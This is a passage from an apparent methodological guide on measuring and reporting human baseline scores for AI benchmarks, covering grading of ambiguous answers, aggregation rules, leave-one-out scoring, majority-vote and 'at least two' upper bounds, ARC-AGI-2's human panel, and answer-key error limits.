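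A majority vote can hide uncertainty about how to grade an ambiguous question. One question in the contest that Min and colleagues describe was who has the most Super Bowl rings. "Who" could mean a player, any person or a team. The three graders each gave a different rating to "Pittsburgh Steelers", the correct answer if the question meant a team. Two of them rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings than he does.

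### Partial answers, hedges and "I don't know"

Partial credit makes the most difference when the questions are unclear. In the same contest, the best program scored 67% when only definitely correct answers counted and 80% when possibly correct ones counted too. On the clearest half of the questions, it scored 83% and 86%. Rewriting vague questions beforehand will leave far fewer half-right answers to argue about.

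When graders have to give partial credit, separate yes-or-no criteria are safer than one overall mark. For example, if a question asks for a cause and a remedy, each can earn half a point, so graders don't have to agree on how much a "mostly right" answer is worth.

A hedge such as "I think" shouldn't affect the grade, so "I think it was 1912" is correct only if 1912 is the right answer. TruthfulQA's labels treat hedges this way. An answer that contains two guesses is harder to grade. Under NAQT's *Gameplay Rules* (2025), only the first answer counts, so a player who says "Nixon, Watergate" has answered "Nixon". Extra detail is fine unless it makes the answer wrong.

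How graders treat "I don't know" can change a comparison more than any of these rules. TruthfulQA counts it as true because it asserts nothing false, so a model that always declined to comment would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore graded informativeness separately. The human participant's answers were both true and informative 87% of the time, compared with 21% for the best model. That is a lead of 66 points, up from 36 on truth alone. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so their scores are closer to the measure that requires both truth and informativeness.

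### Judges and protests in trivia contests

Organizers of trivia contests expect the answer key to be incomplete sometimes. For a match between programs and teams of trivia enthusiasts, Min and colleagues had a human judge research the answers and accept any that were "actually correct". One question asked what it means to cross over the rainbow bridge. The key had only "heaven", but the judge could also accept "to pass away". A surname was enough unless it was ambiguous, as "Roosevelt" is.

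In NAQT's tournaments, the moderator can ask a player who says "Roosevelt" for more information. A written test doesn't allow this, so the question has to state how much detail the answer needs. In a live study, the researcher could ask a follow-up, but would then have to give the model the same second chance.

Players can also protest. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe how officials write a summary of the dispute that all parties accept, then send it to outside experts without naming the parties. On *Jeopardy!*, an independent advocate for the contestants once raised a clue about an instrument surgeons use to look inside the body. The key said "laparoscope", and a panel of judges ruled that the more general "endoscope" was also right. If the key is wrong, NAQT's rules give the points to a player whose answer fits the clues.

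Boyd-Graber and Börschinger propose a similar process for benchmarks, in which the builders of the competing systems could see all the questions and answers after the test and protest against rulings. A baseline study could offer its participants the same right. In a quiz match, protests can lower a score as well as raise it, because a team can challenge points that its opponents shouldn't have received. But participants in a baseline study have no opponent, and few will complain that a grader was too kind. NAQT rules on factual protests only if they could change the winner. That saves time in a tournament but doesn't suit a baseline, where the percentage itself matters.

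### Reviewing only what the software rejected

Many researchers save work by grading in two stages. Software accepts the answers that match the key, and people read only the rest, much as van Noord and Voors did with their Dutch puzzles. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading software, reports that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based graders accept are correct, but the graders reject 7% to 14% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of the correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

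However, the review can only raise the score, because people check the rejected answers but never see the ones wrongly accepted. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) describes a system with the same bias. Students are told to report a grading error only if correcting it would help them, so errors in their favour stay in the results.

Suppose that participants give 500 answers and the software accepts 380, or 76%. People read the 120 rejections and overturn 45, so the count of correct answers rises to 425 and the score to 85%. Someone then checks a random 60 of the 380 accepted answers and finds that two are wrong. If the same share of all the accepted answers is wrong, that makes about 13, and the score falls to about 82.5%:

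(380 × 58/60 + 45) / 500 ≈ 0.825

With only two errors in the sample, the correction is rough. The true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be from under 1% to about 11%, which would put the score between 76% and 85%. A larger sample would narrow this range. Graders should also see the accepted and rejected answers mixed together, so that they don't know what the software decided. A grader who knows that every answer on the list was rejected may look for reasons to accept them.

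The risk is larger when the first stage uses a model judge, which can accept an answer that only sounds right. In Knight and colleagues' random sample, people and the judge disagreed on seven answers, and people were stricter on six of them. The judge in *BLUEX v2* also erred mostly by accepting too much. Reading only the rejections would have missed most of these errors. Even simple rules can accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports a program that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

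### The same review for the model

If graders review the participants' rejected answers, they must review the model's too. Suppose a model also starts with 380 accepted answers out of 500. If graders review only the participants' rejected answers, the participants will appear to lead by 85% to 76%, entirely because of the review.

Some answerers lose more points than others when software grades strictly, so adding the same number of points to the model's score doesn't solve this. In the contest that Min and colleagues describe, two small programs scored 33.4% and 32.1% on exact match. Hand grading raised the first to 39.4% and the second to 42.2%, which reversed their order. The two leading programs also changed places.

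When there are too many answers to read, a designer can estimate the software's error rates from a sample and correct the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

corrected score = (p + r − 1) / (r + s − 1)

where p is the share of answers that the software accepts, s the share of correct answers that it accepts, and r the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In the example above, p is 0.76, s is about 0.89 and r about 0.86, and the formula again gives about 82.5%.

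The error rates used to correct a score have to be measured on the same kind of answerer. Suppose the model has learned to write in the key's format, so the software accepts 98% of its correct answers instead of 89%. With r unchanged, its corrected score is only about 74%. A designer who used the participants' error rates would report 82.5% and wrongly conclude that the model tied with the participants. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this problem even in comparisons between two models, and adds that small samples make the correction unstable. The safest plan is to grade a separate random sample by hand for the people and for each model, including both accepted and rejected answers.

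## Calculating the human baseline

After grading, the designer has a list of right and wrong answers and needs one score for a typical individual. The designer can calculate this score in several ways, which can give very different results from the same answers.

### Five calculations

Suppose five people give 200 answers between them. One is an enthusiast who answers 120 items and gets 90% right. The other four answer 20 items each and score 70%, 65%, 55% and 20%. Overall, 80% of the 160 answers to factual questions are right, and 55% of the 40 answers to puzzles are right.

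In the formulas below, each of N participants gives n answers, of which c are correct. In each of K categories, the participants together give A answers, of which C are correct.

| Figure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | Σc / Σn | 75% |
| Mean of participants' scores | (1/N) Σ(c/n) | 60% |
| Mean over categories | (1/K) Σ(C/A) | 67.5% |
| Median | the middle participant's score | 65% |
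| 80th percentile | the score that 80% of participants do not exceed | 70% |

The pooled mean gives every answer equal weight, so 60% of it comes from the enthusiast. The mean of participants' scores gives every person equal weight. The difference between them is

pooled mean − mean of participants' scores = Cov(n, s) / n̄

where s is a participant's score, n̄ is the average number of answers per person, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people who answer more items also tend to score higher. The two means are equal if everyone answers the same number of items. With volunteers who can stop when they like, the pooled mean will usually be higher, because people who are doing well tend to continue.

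A baseline describes a typical person, so the mean or median of participants' scores is the natural choice. The median is useful when some participants don't try. If 16 people score 80% and four click at random and score 25%, the mean is 69% but the median is still 80%. A designer can easily publish both the mean and the median.

### The same 300 questions for everyone

*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong et al., 2026) contains 1,000 questions about people in videos, such as what someone needs and whether this is a good moment to speak to them. Five people each answered the same 300 questions and scored between 84.3% and 86.7%. Because they all answered the same number, the pooled mean and the mean of their scores are both 85.27%. The median score is 84.67%, and the mean accuracy over the eight categories is 84.82%. The categories had 31 to 47 questions each, so weighting them equally made little difference.

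The full benchmark is much less balanced, with 320 questions about psychological understanding but only 72 about timing. MiniCPM-V4.5, a small model that does badly on several of the smaller categories, scores 69.7% when its category scores are averaged and about 73% when all questions are pooled. Comparing its pooled score with the human category mean would shrink the human lead from about 15 points to 12.

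Hu and colleagues report models' scores by category, so the comparable human score is 84.82%. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored nearly the same, at 85.68%. But on timing, people scored 79.4% and the best of eight leading models scored 66.7%, a gap of about 13 points that the averages don't show. The size of this gap is only approximate because the people answered a sample of the questions, while the models answered the full set.

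### Different questions for different people

SloPragEval tests whether people and models understand what a Slovene speaker means by a remark such as "It was so green" about a holiday in the forest. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) sent each volunteer a random batch of 50 of the 300 questions, and 57 people completed theirs. Each question received at least six answers and 9.5 on average, for a total of 2,850.

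The 57 individual scores averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Brglez and Vintar also combined the answers into six complete sets, as if six people had each taken the whole test. On the 240 questions reserved for testing models, these sets averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The sets have the advantage of covering exactly the questions the models answered. GPT-5 scored 81% on those questions with Slovene instructions.

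The standard deviation of the sets says little about how much people differ, because each set mixes strong and weak participants. The standard deviation of individual scores can also mislead. It was largest, at 16 points, on questions about speakers who express themselves in an obscure or roundabout way, where the average score was 68%. But each volunteer answered only about ten of these questions. Even if everyone had exactly a 68% chance of getting each one right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of

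√(0.68 × 0.32 / 10) ≈ 0.15

or 15 points. Subtracting the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) leaves a real difference between people of only about 6 points. A designer who wants to know how much individuals vary has to give each person many more than ten questions of a kind.

### Is a high percentile still a baseline?

AutumnBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, has 129 problems set in small interactive grid worlds. A participant explores a world to learn its rules, then has to reach a goal, notice when a rule changes, or pick the right contents for a hidden area from six options. Each of the 517 paid participants attempted five problems, so each problem received about 20 attempts. The "human" score on a problem is the 80th percentile of the scores from those attempts, and the average of these "human" scores over all problems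 is 90.2%.

Low effort was a real concern, even after attention checks, and an average that includes people who barely tried would underestimate what people can do. But the percentile does much more than remove them. On a pass-or-fail problem, the 80th percentile of 20 attempts is a pass as soon as five people succeed. If everyone has the same chance of solving each problem, this is what happens to the score:

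| One person's chance of success | Score at the 80th percentile |
|---|---|
| 17% (guessing among six options) | 23% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 40% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% |

A group of people who each solve half the problems would get a nearly perfect "human" score. A score of 90.2% guarantees only that the average attempt earned at least about 23%, because a quarter of the attempts at each problem have to reach the percentile and the rest could all score zero. The true average is probably much higher, but only the human mean or median could show whether a typical participant beat Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, which scored 39.9% with one attempt per problem.

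The 90.2% is good evidence that people can solve the problems, but it is not a baseline for a typical individual. It doesn't describe a strong individual either, because different people succeed on different problems. The 80th percentile of participants' total scores would at least describe a person who did better than most, although with five problems each those totals would be very coarse. To measure engaged people, it is better to define engagement by behaviour, such as time spent exploring, before looking at the scores, and then take the median score of those who qualify.

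### Scoring people against each other

In many reading benchmarks, the answer key consists of people's answers, so there is no separate key for grading people. Designers therefore use leave-one-out scoring, in which they remove one person's answer from the key and grade it against the others.

*SQuAD* made this method popular. At least three paid workers marked the shortest span of a passage that answered each question, and the designers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the rest as the key. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, the instructions suggested spending two minutes on five questions, or 24 seconds each. The score therefore reflects people labeling quickly, who might have done better in a test.

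The published human score on SQuAD also depends on the method. The original paper gives a token F1 of 86.8%. *NewsQA* (2016) cites 90.5% as the designers' figure but reports 80.7% using a different method. The best published model at the time scored 77.8%, which is about 13 points below the first of these two figures and three below the second. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a human score of 91.2%, which models passed in September 2018.

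When one fixed answer serves as the human attempt, the human score depends partly on which answer was picked. *FQuAD* (d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues, 2020), a French counterpart to SQuAD, collected three answers per question, used each in turn as the attempt, and averaged the three results. People scored 91.2% on token F1 and 75.9% on exact match, while the best model scored 92.2% and 82.1%.

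Leave-one-out scoring puts people at a disadvantage if the model's answers are graded against all three key answers and each person's against only two. Grading the model with the same answer removed from the key, and averaging its score over the three possible removals as is done for people, corrects this.

### Why disagreement lowers the score

Leave-one-out scoring measures agreement rather than correctness. In an example from d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues, acceptable answers about the date of Napoleon's coronation include "May 1804", "in May 1804" and "1804". If three people each give a different one of these answers, no two match exactly, so the human score on exact match is zero. The token F1 scores are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.67, which average 76%.

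The loss is easy to calculate for exact match. Suppose a question has several acceptable answers, and a share p of people gives each one. The expected score of one person graded against m others is

1 − Σ p(1 − p)ᵐ

where the sum runs over the different answers. With two equally popular answers, a person graded against two others scores 75% on average, even though everyone is right. Against five others, the score rises to 97%. With three equally popular answers, the two figures are 56% and 87%. A human score can therefore rise simply because the designer collected more answers per item.

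For their "lesser estimate" on TyDi QA, Clark and colleagues resampled over all the possible ways of grading one of three answers against the other two, so that the result would not depend on who was left out. Their quality check suggests that the estimate is too low. Experts reviewed 200 Finnish and Russian examples and judged 93% of the short answers correct, but people's leave-one-out scores on short answers were only 65.3 in Finnish and 76.0 in Russian.

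Some of the lost points were for real mistakes, not just disagreement between correct answers. The experts also found that people who marked a question as having no answer were right only 85% of the time. One question asked when the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi won his first title. Two people correctly chose 1997, but the third chose 2001, which stood out in a long list of years. On another question, both "yes" and "no" were acceptable. Leave-one-out scoring penalises mistakes and differences between acceptable answers in the same way.

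A leave-one-out score can also overstate human performance. If all three people had chosen 2001, each would have received full marks. The score is therefore not a guaranteed minimum, although it will usually be too low on questions with many acceptable answers. Having experts grade a sample of the same answers, as Clark and colleagues did, gives some idea of the size of the error.

Clark and colleagues also warn against comparing scores between languages. People scored 93.3 on short answers in Telugu and 53.3 in Japanese, but each language had its own questions, articles and annotators. The overall score of 70.1 is the mean over the ten languages other than English, so it is not the score of any single group of people.

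### More than one population

A designer who tests novices, students and specialists should calculate a separate score for each group. In the LabOPBench study of laboratory decisions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five PhD participants averaged 45.9%. Averaging all ten together would give 38.5%, which describes neither group. With 20 undergraduates instead of five, the combined score would drop to 34.0%, even if each group's average stayed the same.

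The gap between groups is often more informative than either score, because many faults in a benchmark affect both groups. If a random 10% of LabOPBench's answer keys were wrong, the PhD participants would lose about 4.6 points, but the gap would shrink by only 1.5. The gap also shows whether the items measure expertise. If specialists barely beat novices on a specialist benchmark, the items may not need special knowledge, the options may give the answers away, or the keys may be wrong.

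A model's score is easier to interpret alongside the scores of two human groups. On LabOPBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, about 85% of the way from the undergraduates' score to the PhD participants' score. On AwarenessBench, high-school students and engineers scored only four points apart, so the choice of comparison group hardly matters, and a model's position between them would mean very little. Even the 15-point gap between LabOPBench's two groups is uncertain with five people in each, and a benchmark designer should publish a confidence interval for it.

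The gap between specialists' and students' scores reflects expertise alone only if both groups have the same items, conditions, grading and aggregation rule. If only the specialists are paid or allowed to use the internet, the gap will also reflect those differences.

### What to publish with a baseline

A reader needs at least seven facts to interpret a human score. SloPragEval shows how little space they take up:

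| What to state | SloPragEval |
|---|---|
| Population and recruitment | Volunteers who responded to a call on social media |
| Number of people | 57, out of 79 questionnaires sent |
| Items | All 300, in random batches of 50 |
| Answers per item | At least 6, average 9.5 |
| Conditions | Questions sent by email, with no further instructions |
| Grading | Multiple choice, one correct option |
| Aggregation rule | Mean of individual scores: 84%, standard deviation 6 points |

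The testing conditions are the weakest entry, because people who receive questions by email can take as long as they like and look things up. A benchmark designer should state whether either was allowed. If several populations were tested, each needs its own column.

For PsycheMME, Hu and colleagues list every participant's score but describe the five participants only as annotators. Five researchers with a background in psychology had earlier reviewed the benchmark's questions and answers. If the participants were those same researchers, they had already seen the questions, and 85% would be a poor guide to how anyone else would score.

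Later readers can also fill in missing details incorrectly. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes SQuAD's human score as coming from people answering multiple-choice questions, but the workers had no answer options and marked their answers in the passage.

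## Upper bounds from combining many people's answers

A typical person's score doesn't show how much better people could do on a benchmark. To estimate that, designers usually combine the answers they already have. They can:

- take the score of the best participant;
- hold a majority vote on each item and grade the winning answers;
- take the highest score that anyone got on each item, known as the per-item maximum;
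- count the items that at least k people solved, where k is usually one or two.

When every answer is either right or wrong, the per-item maximum equals the share of items that at least one person solved.

These methods can give very different results. Suppose five people answer independently, and each has a 70% chance, p, of getting any item right.

| Way of counting | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
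| Average person | p | 70% |
| Majority vote | 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ | 84% |
| At least two right | 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴ | 97% |
| At least one right | 1 − (1 − p)⁵ | 99.8% |

Adding more people always raises the share of items that at least one person gets right. It improves the majority vote only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If each person had a 40% chance of being right, five people would score 32% by majority vote, compared with 40% for one person alone.

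The 84% figure applies when the right answer needs three of the five votes to win, as it does when there are only two options. On free-answer items, people who are wrong often give different wrong answers, so two votes can be enough for the right answer to win. If no two wrong answers ever matched, the vote would score about 97%.

The best participant's score depends partly on luck. If five equally good people each have a 70% chance on every item of a 100-item test, the highest of their scores will average about 75%. With 100 such people, it will average about 81%. The winner's expected score on a new test is still 70%. A designer can avoid this inflation by using half the items to choose the best participant and reporting that person's score on the other half.

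People's scores can differ by much more than luck would explain. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one. In *H-ARC* (2024), 1,729 paid online workers were given five puzzles each from the public sets. On the public evaluation set, the workers averaged 64.2% with three tries per puzzle, but 98.8% of the puzzles were each solved by at least one worker. The public puzzles were, if anything, easier than the private ones, so the two people who tried the private puzzles were far from typical.

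### When people make the same mistakes

The calculations for the group of five assume that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In practice, people share misconceptions and find the same items hard. Suppose each of the five still averages 70%, but has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 75 of 100 items and only a 10% chance on the other 25, which exploit a common misconception.

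| Way of counting | Independent mistakes | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 70% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 84% | 75% |
| At least two right | 97% | 77% |
| At least one right | 99.8% | 85% |

Adding a thousand more people would leave the majority vote at 75%, because most of them would believe the same falsehood. The share of items with at least one right answer would rise towards 100%, since someone in a large enough crowd will avoid the mistake or guess correctly.

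Van Noord and Voors's Dutch puzzles show how much mistakes can overlap. If the errors in the three human attempts had been independent, all three would have failed on about 19 of the 200 puzzles, but all three failed on 43.

People's errors also overlap in *QuALITY* (2021), a benchmark of questions about long texts. *QuALITY* labels about half of its questions "hard" because most people got them wrong in a timed test. Three new people later answered each of 367 questions, and their majority vote scored 93.5% overall, 97.0% on the easy questions and 89.1% on the hard ones. The vote was therefore wrong more than three times as often on the hard questions as on the easy ones.

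A majority-vote accuracy of 93.5% would imply that each of the three readers scored about 84% if they were equally good and made independent mistakes, but 93.5% if they always made the same mistakes. The vote's accuracy therefore can't replace a baseline for individuals. QuALITY's answer key is also a majority vote, by other readers and the question's writer. If most readers misunderstand a passage in the same way, the vote and the key will agree on a wrong answer.

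Switching from one person to a vote can also make two versions of a benchmark hard to compare. For SQuAD 2.0, researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority, breaking ties in favour of giving an answer and preferring shorter answers to longer ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) describes the vote as a way to reduce noise from individual workers and says the original SQuAD probably underestimated human accuracy by testing a single person. That is a fair criticism of the original score as an upper bound, but a single person's score is a better baseline for one typical worker than a vote is, since typical workers make careless mistakes.

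### Twenty annotators combined into one

A simple vote needs an extra rule when some people find no answer at all. This often happens in Natural Questions, the benchmark built from Google searches. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who had experts grade some of its answers by hand, also collected 25 annotations on each of 302 examples. From these they built what they call a super-annotator, which works as follows:

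1. Set aside five of the 25 annotations as the answer key.
2. Count how many of the other 20 annotators found an answer.
3. If fewer than eight did, predict that the page has no answer.
4. Otherwise, predict the answer that most of the 20 chose.
5. Grade the prediction against the five annotations in the key. If at least two of those five contain an answer, the prediction must match one of them. If fewer than two do, the correct prediction is "no answer".

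The scores below combine precision, the share of predicted answers that are correct, with recall, the share of answerable items that get a correct answer. The formula is the same as for token F1, but it counts whole items instead of words.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, one annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Long answers, super-annotator | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Short answers, one annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
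| Short answers, super-annotator | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

Recall improves more than precision, which suggests that one person often misses an answer that others find. Short answers score lower partly because people choose different words. The most popular long answer accounts for 83% of the long answers annotators gave, compared with 64% for short answers.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a model can beat a single annotator on this measure without reading any better. One question in their data asks where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle. Of the 25 annotators, six chose "to the lungs", four "the lungs", four "lungs" and six more precise phrases, while five found no adequate short answer. Suppose five new people with the same habits wrote the answer key. Someone who always answered "to the lungs" would match at least one of them about 74% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator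 would do so only about 41% of the time, assuming the six precise phrases were all different. A model can learn from its training data which wording annotators prefer.

The same applies to deciding whether to answer. If everyone who finds an answer chooses the same one, the best strategy is to give it whenever at least 31% of annotators would, because only two of the key's five annotators need to have found it. A single annotator who overlooks the answer can't benefit from this. The super-annotator's threshold of eight in 20, or 40%, is higher, which makes sense because people who find an answer don't always choose the same one.

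Clark and colleagues call this approach "a game with preferred answers", in which players do best by predicting what most annotators would choose. They estimate that the super-annotator raised human performance on Natural Questions by about 15 points.

A model that scores 80 on long answers is therefore ahead of one annotator but about seven points below the super-annotator. The super-annotator's score of 87.2 isn't a strict limit, because 20 annotations give only a rough idea of what people prefer, and a model trained on a very large number of examples might predict it better. It also isn't the score of a perfect reader, since an anatomist who always gave the full name of the artery would be right but would rarely match the key.

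### HotpotQA and the best pair of workers

The super-annotator's answer is chosen without using the five annotations that grade it, whereas the upper bound for HotpotQA is computed by choosing both the answer and the key after people's answers have been collected. For *HOTPOTQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question concerns Mother Love Bone, a rock group that lost a member shortly before its album *Apple* came out, and asks which band that musician had played in earlier.

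For 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the researchers collected answers from at least three additional workers. They compared the original worker's answer with the new ones and took the closest match, which gave an average token F1 of 91.40. To calculate the upper bound, they treated each worker's answer in turn as the prediction, compared it with everyone else's, and kept the highest score for each question, which raised the average to 98.77. The increase was much larger when the workers also had to select exactly the same supporting sentences, from 52.3% for the original workers to 84.6% for the upper bound.

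A question gets full marks whenever any two workers give the same answer, even if both are wrong. If one worker is right and the others make different mistakes, the right answer can score zero. The maximum can therefore be high even when no worker knows the answer. If four workers each picked at random from five possible answers, at least two would match 81% of the time, but a given worker would match at least one of the others only 49% of the time.

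Yang and colleagues interpret the near-perfect scores as evidence that at least some workers agree on most questions. The data support that interpretation, but agreement between the best-matched workers is not a limit on what a model can score. Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that answer keys chosen this way are not representative of those models face, so the bound may be unattainable. They recommend keeping the key fixed and averaging over the annotations it might have contained, as they did for Natural Questions.

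### What ARC-AGI-2's 100% means

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-2, lists a "human panel" on its leaderboard with a score of 100%, though no person or team got that score. ARC Prize's announcement, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), explains that each puzzle was solved by at least two people in two attempts or fewer, and that the designers excluded puzzles that failed this test.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe the testing in more detail in the *ARC-AGI-2* technical paper. They call the 407 participants volunteers, but paid each of them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every solved puzzle. Participants worked alone in a conference room. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, some of which belonged to the same puzzle. Each person tried 33 grids on average, while each of the three evaluation sets has 120 puzzles.

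The available sources give several human scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Average success rate per puzzle, in the final benchmark |
| 66% | Share of attempted test grids that people solved, in the final benchmark |
| 62% | Share of all attempts that succeeded, including attempts at puzzles that were later rejected |
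| 60% | Average human score given by Epoch AI |
| 53% or lower | Average reconstructed from the number of people who solved each puzzle |

A model that scored 85% would be 15 points behind people by the figure in the first row and ahead of them by every other figure. The 66% is ambiguous. The January 2026 revision of the technical paper describes it as a share of all attempts, but the earlier version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), describes it as the average test-taker's score. The two would be equal only by coincidence or if everyone attempted the same number of puzzles.

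The 75% average probably overstates how well people do on the evaluation sets, because it seems to include the puzzles that most people found easy, which the designers put into the public training set. The reconstruction avoids this problem by using only the semi-private evaluation set, on which ARC Prize tests commercial models. The technical paper's chart suggests that an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in that set. ARC Prize says nine or ten people attempted each one, which would put the average success rate between 48% and 53%.

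But the technical paper's totals cast doubt on that number of attempts. Dividing the 13,405 attempts by the 1,417 puzzles in the announcement gives 9.5 per puzzle. But those were attempts at test grids, and about a third of the puzzles had more than one grid, so a person who tried both grids of a puzzle would count twice. Dividing by the 1,848 grids gives about 7.3 attempts per grid. The chart's caption indicates that it counts people who solved test grids, and 4.8 out of 7.3 is 66%, which matches the paper's figure.

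This doesn't prove that 66% is right for the evaluation set, because the 7.3 is an average over all candidate puzzles, including the rejected ones. A typical participant probably solved between half and two thirds of the evaluation puzzles. Even that may underestimate ability, because the researchers counted any view of more than five seconds as an attempt. Sessions had a fixed length and each solved puzzle earned a bonus, so people had good reason to look at a hard puzzle and skip it.

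A puzzle passed selection if two people each solved at least one of its test grids, so it could pass even if nobody solved all of them. Chollet and colleagues add that two independent testers later "completed" every evaluation puzzle. If that means they solved every grid, then people have fully solved all the evaluation puzzles.

### Why hard puzzles pass an "at least two" rule

Whether a puzzle passes depends on how many people try it. The table shows the chance that at least two people solve a puzzle, given one person's chance of solving it.

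| One person's chance | 2 people try | 9 people try | 20 people try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 23% | 61% |
| 20% | 4% | 56% | 93% |
| 50% | 25% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A puzzle that only one person in five can solve is therefore more likely than not to pass with nine people. With seven people, which may be closer to the real number for ARC-AGI-2, its chance is 42%. A designer can include nearly every puzzle by recruiting more people. AutumnBench's 80th-percentile score similarly overstates how well a typical person does.

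The rule also makes the remaining puzzles look easier than they are. Among puzzles with a true success rate of 20%, those that pass a test with nine people will average about 30% in that test, because the rule removes the puzzles on which people were unlucky. If nine new people tried the same puzzles, the average would be about 20%. A fair baseline therefore needs participants whose answers were not used to select the puzzles.

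*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports both the average score and the share of puzzles solved by at least two people, without removing any puzzles. Its 200 grid puzzles represent real objects and physical processes, such as melting ice. Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, or about eight per puzzle. They were right 58.35% of the time, and at least two people solved 93.5% of the puzzles. Ignoring small slips, such as one or two wrongly coloured cells, raises the average to 68.96% and the "at least two" score, which was already near its maximum, to 96%.

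One of the puzzles represents Kepler's second law, under which a line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of the six people who tried it succeeded, so it failed the rule. Chen and colleagues kept it because they thought the result depended on whether the participants remembered their physics. Failing the rule doesn't prove that an item is too hard or badly made, because six other students might have included two who remembered the law.

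Combining attempts can raise a model's score in the same way. GPT-5.2 solved 38.3% of the ARCANA puzzles when it received them as text and 37.3% when it also received images and a prompt to think of analogies. It solved 48.3% in at least one of the two conditions, with up to 12 attempts in all. The people scored 58.35% with one attempt each, so their ten-point lead understates their advantage. The gap between 93.5% and 48.3% doesn't measure a difference in ability, because the first figure combines different people and the second combines repeated attempts by one model.

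A designer who reports an "at least k" score should also publish how many people tried each item and how many succeeded, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* does for a later benchmark. Readers can then calculate the average and see which items barely met the threshold.

### Which scores could anyone reach?

A score is attainable if someone could earn it without seeing the answer key. The best participant has already done so, although luck may have helped. A group can reach its majority-vote score by counting its votes, and it can also apply the super-annotator's rule, since the rule uses none of the annotations in the key. These scores are sensible upper bounds for a group of people, though a model may still exceed them.

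A group can't reliably reach its per-item maximum. In the example of five independent people, the vote scores 84%, and at least one person is right on 99.8% of the items. The 16-point difference comes entirely from items that only a minority answers correctly. To score 99.8%, the group would have to know when to overrule its majority and whom to believe instead. An "at least two" score has the same problem, because three people who share a mistake may outvote the two who are right.

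How close a real group could get to the per-item maximum depends on whether its members can recognise a right answer. On an ARC puzzle, one person can explain a rule and the others can check it against the examples, so a group that talked might solve most of the puzzles that any member could solve alone. But if four people think Sydney is the capital of Australia and the fifth says Canberra, nothing in the question shows who is right. On factual questions without reference material, only someone who already knew the answers could be sure of reaching the maximum.

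Even someone who knew every right answer could score below HotpotQA's upper bound of 98.77, because the score also depends on the words that two of the workers happened to choose.

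## Upper bounds set by errors and ambiguity in the answer key

An upper bound can also come from the answer key instead of from people's answers. If a share e of the keys are wrong, a perfect answerer scores

1 − e

With e = 6%, this upper bound is 94%. A designer can estimate it by checking keys, without testing a single participant.

Ambiguous items lower the bound further. If another 4% of the items have two equally good answers and the key lists only one, a perfect answerer will pick the listed one about half the time and lose two more points, which makes the bound 92%. A model that has learned which answers the key's writers prefer will lose less, just as a model can learn the annotators' favourite wording in Natural Questions.

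### Scores above the bound

Anyone who scores above 1 − e must have matched some of the wrong keys. If a is the share of sound items answered correctly and m the share of wrong keys matched, the score is

(1 − e)a + em

When e is 6%, a model that scores 96% must have matched at least a third of the wrong keys, because answering every correctly keyed item right earns only 94 points. The model may have memorised the keys from its training data, guessed, or made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Guessing among four options matches a quarter of the wrong keys on average and adds 1.5 points, so guessing on those items could nearly explain the score.

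Or the estimate of e may be too high. If it comes from finding 12 wrong keys in a random sample of 200, the true share could plausibly be from 3.5% to 10%. The bound would then lie between 90% and 96.5%, and a score of 96% might not exceed it.

Correcting the keys is a good test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the old keys would lose points. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports such a test on a task where models choose the sense of a word in a sentence. Reviewers checked 363 doubtful keys and changed 211. On those 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5, which is strong evidence that it wasn't repeating the old keys. But a panel of models had chosen which keys to review, so wrong keys that every model had memorised would probably have gone unnoticed.

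### Finding faulty items in people's answers

A baseline study can also uncover bad keys. Besides reading the rejected answers, graders can look for items on which strong participants agree with each other but not with the key.

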